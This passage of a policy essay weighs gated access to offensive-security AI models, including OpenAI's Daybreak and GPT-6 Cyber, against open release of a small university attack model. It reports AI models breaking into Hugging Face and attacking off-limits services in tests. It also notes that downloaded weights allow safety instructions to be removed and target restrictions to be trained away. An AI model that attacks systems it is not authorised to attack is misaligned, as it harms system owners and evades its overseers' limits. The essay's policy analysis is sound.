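If recipients never get the files, they can't leak them. Policy researchers call it *structured access* when people use a model under its developer's control instead of downloading it. In 2026 the large AI companies offered their most capable security models this way, and OpenAI has described its system in the most detail.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to find unknown flaws, turn them into working attacks and refuse fewer requests. It completed 95.0% of requests on an internal test that included requests about privilege escalation, compared with 1.5% for the general model it was based on. OpenAI offers it through Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised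 ones.

OpenAI wants trusted defenders to have these abilities before attackers use similar ones at scale. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the time before that happens a "defender's window". The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* calls the idea a reasonable but unfalsifiable bet, because nobody can prove that the window closed at the right moment.

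The next model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November with tighter restrictions. OpenAI rates it "Critical", the highest cyber level in its risk framework, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the new model to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These exploits could take an attacker from an ordinary account to full control. The Vienna model can do this too, but only by exploiting textbook mistakes, while many of OpenAI's exploits would work against a well-run server until its owner installed a patch.

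OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the whole tier within weeks. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the checks. An organisation may have to verify its business with an outside company before OpenAI assesses its suitability. Staff must use the organisation's central login system, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. Access is off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects.

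OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more broadly when deciding whom to approve. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell access or give it to outsiders. OpenAI also monitors use.

Some of the restrictions apply to the model's behaviour. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher authorises. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a test that gives the model a difficult assignment among easily hacked services that are off limits. GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When GPT-6 Cyber also had safety instructions, it attacked them in none.

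Companies run these programmes to sell products as well as to reduce risk. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, and Shao describes it as part of a push to sell security tools to large companies. Google and Anthropic also have programmes for vetted defenders. Restricted access is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, as with Microsoft's security model.

### Why a university can't copy most of this

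Nearly all of OpenAI's controls only work while the model stays on servers that OpenAI or a contracted partner controls, so they are no use to a university that releases a small model for download. Hardware keys and approved network addresses restrict who can log in, but people can run a downloaded model without logging in. They could also delete any safety instructions and, with a little more training, make the model stop restricting itself to authorised targets.

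The university could host the model itself, but it would need staff to verify applicants, watch for misuse and respond to incidents. Misuse could happen years later, after the research grant has ended and the doctoral students have left. Hosting would also remove the main reason for making the model small, which is that a defender can run it without sending details of an internal network to anyone else. Hugging Face found that this mattered when it used a model on its own servers to investigate the July intrusion.

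A limited form of gated release is more realistic. The team could keep the weights private during peer review and let reviewers run the model on university computers, against practice machines the university provides. Reviewers could then verify the main result and try new tasks. After the review, the team could share the weights with a few institutions under written agreements. This takes some work but doesn't require a permanent security department, and the team could still publish the weights later.

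### A tiered-release proposal applied to a small model

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would make these choices less dependent on each developer. They propose that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download it. Others might run it in a sandbox without obtaining its weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

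They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds by testing models against specific threats, but they don't propose any figures, so it is unclear where a small attack model would belong. The proposal concerns highly capable general-purpose models and treats size as an imperfect guide to ability. Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded text models are about 400 times larger than others and argue that one set of rules shouldn't cover them all. By that reasoning, a model with 4 billion parameters would probably be open by default, perhaps without anyone testing it.

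A test against a specific threat could give a different result. The Vienna model came close to models many times its size on privilege escalation, so an institute might restrict the model if it tested only that skill, but would almost certainly leave it open if it tested whether the model could run a whole attack.

Another limitation is that the tiers apply to models, while the generator and data are the parts of a recipe that last longest. Elsewhere in their report, Özcan and colleagues warn that releasing training data along with a model can make the model easier to retrain and repurpose, and they want funders to pay for research into which components add the most risk. The proposal would suit security recipes better if it assigned a tier to each artifact. Reviewers might then restrict the generator but leave the Vienna weights open, because comparable models already exist.

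They would also invest in safeguards inside the weights, including methods that erase dangerous knowledge or resist retraining. These could help the maker of a general model, but they make no sense for a model built for attack, since erasing the dangerous skill would remove what the model was trained to do.

Their strictest rule is that a developer must not release a model if it can't do so safely. For a small attack model, whether this rule blocks release depends largely on whether the developer must prove the model safe or others must prove it dangerous. Nobody has shown the Vienna model to be either dangerous in practice or harmless.

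### People without the right credentials

Whoever runs a gated release has to decide whom to trust, and an employer is the easiest evidence to check. In August, OpenAI said individuals and organisations could get approval for either Daybreak tier. Its current rules let individuals apply only for Blue, although a few have Red access as an exception. An independent researcher may therefore be able to use a general model with fewer refusals (Blue), but can't apply for the specialised models (Red).

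O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, worries about the people who maintain open-source software. Large companies depend on this software and can afford the contracts and compliance work that vetted access requires, but many maintainers have no security budget. Vetted companies then find flaws in the software faster than the maintainers can deal with them.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by subsidising access. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports a $1 billion commitment over six months, starting in the United States. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval at the time. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites open-source maintainers, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for credits, but doesn't guarantee that they will receive any. Even if the subsidy is large enough,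 a defender in Kenya or Bolivia has to wait for the programme to expand beyond the United States.

Some security researchers object to such restrictions. The Next Web reports that about 100 signed an open letter when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. They argued that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. Daybreak partly addresses this objection by giving defenders access, but it doesn't help the defenders it turns away.

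The objection is stronger for small models. A bank can probably pass OpenAI's checks or hire penetration testers. A small charity that can't afford either might benefit most from a free agent that runs on an ordinary computer, but it may have nobody with the credentials a university would ask for. A criminal with a stolen university account might look more credible to reviewers than the charity does. Reviewers could give weight to a record of responsibly reported flaws or a recommendation from a known researcher, which would help some independent experts but not the charity's only administrator, who has never reported a flaw.

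### Making use of a delay

A delay can reduce harm even if defenders do nothing, provided the recipe's advantage is temporary. In the earlier invented example comparing a better agent with a new exploit, the agent caused 1,200 extra break-ins a month. If ordinary small models would catch up with that agent in a year anyway, publishing today would add 14,400 break-ins, and publishing in six months would add 7,200. But honest users would also lose half the time in which the agent was better than what they already had.

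A delay achieves more than that only if somebody uses the time to fix flaws. Google repaired a flaw in Chrome that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found, and GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, many of which Mozilla has since fixed. No single company can fix the mistakes that the Vienna model exploits, so owners would each have to check their own machines during the delay.

A research team can't organise that for the whole world, but it could work with people whose decisions affect many machines. Linux distributors could make risky settings harder to choose. Hosting companies could scan customers' servers with permission. Makers of free scanners could add checks for anything the agent finds that their tools miss. Detection companies could study the agent's traces to learn how its commands differ from an administrator's.

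These people would need early access to the agent or its traces, so a useful delay also requires some gated access. They would also need training and support. OpenAI says capable models are useful only if frontline defenders have both, and it has started a pilot that combines access with guided training for American state and local governments.

The team would have to recruit these partners before the delay began. If the partners spent the first two months of a 90-day delay agreeing on terms, they would have about a month left to change anything. Installing a patch, which is a ready-made fix, took a median of 43 days in Verizon's latest figures.
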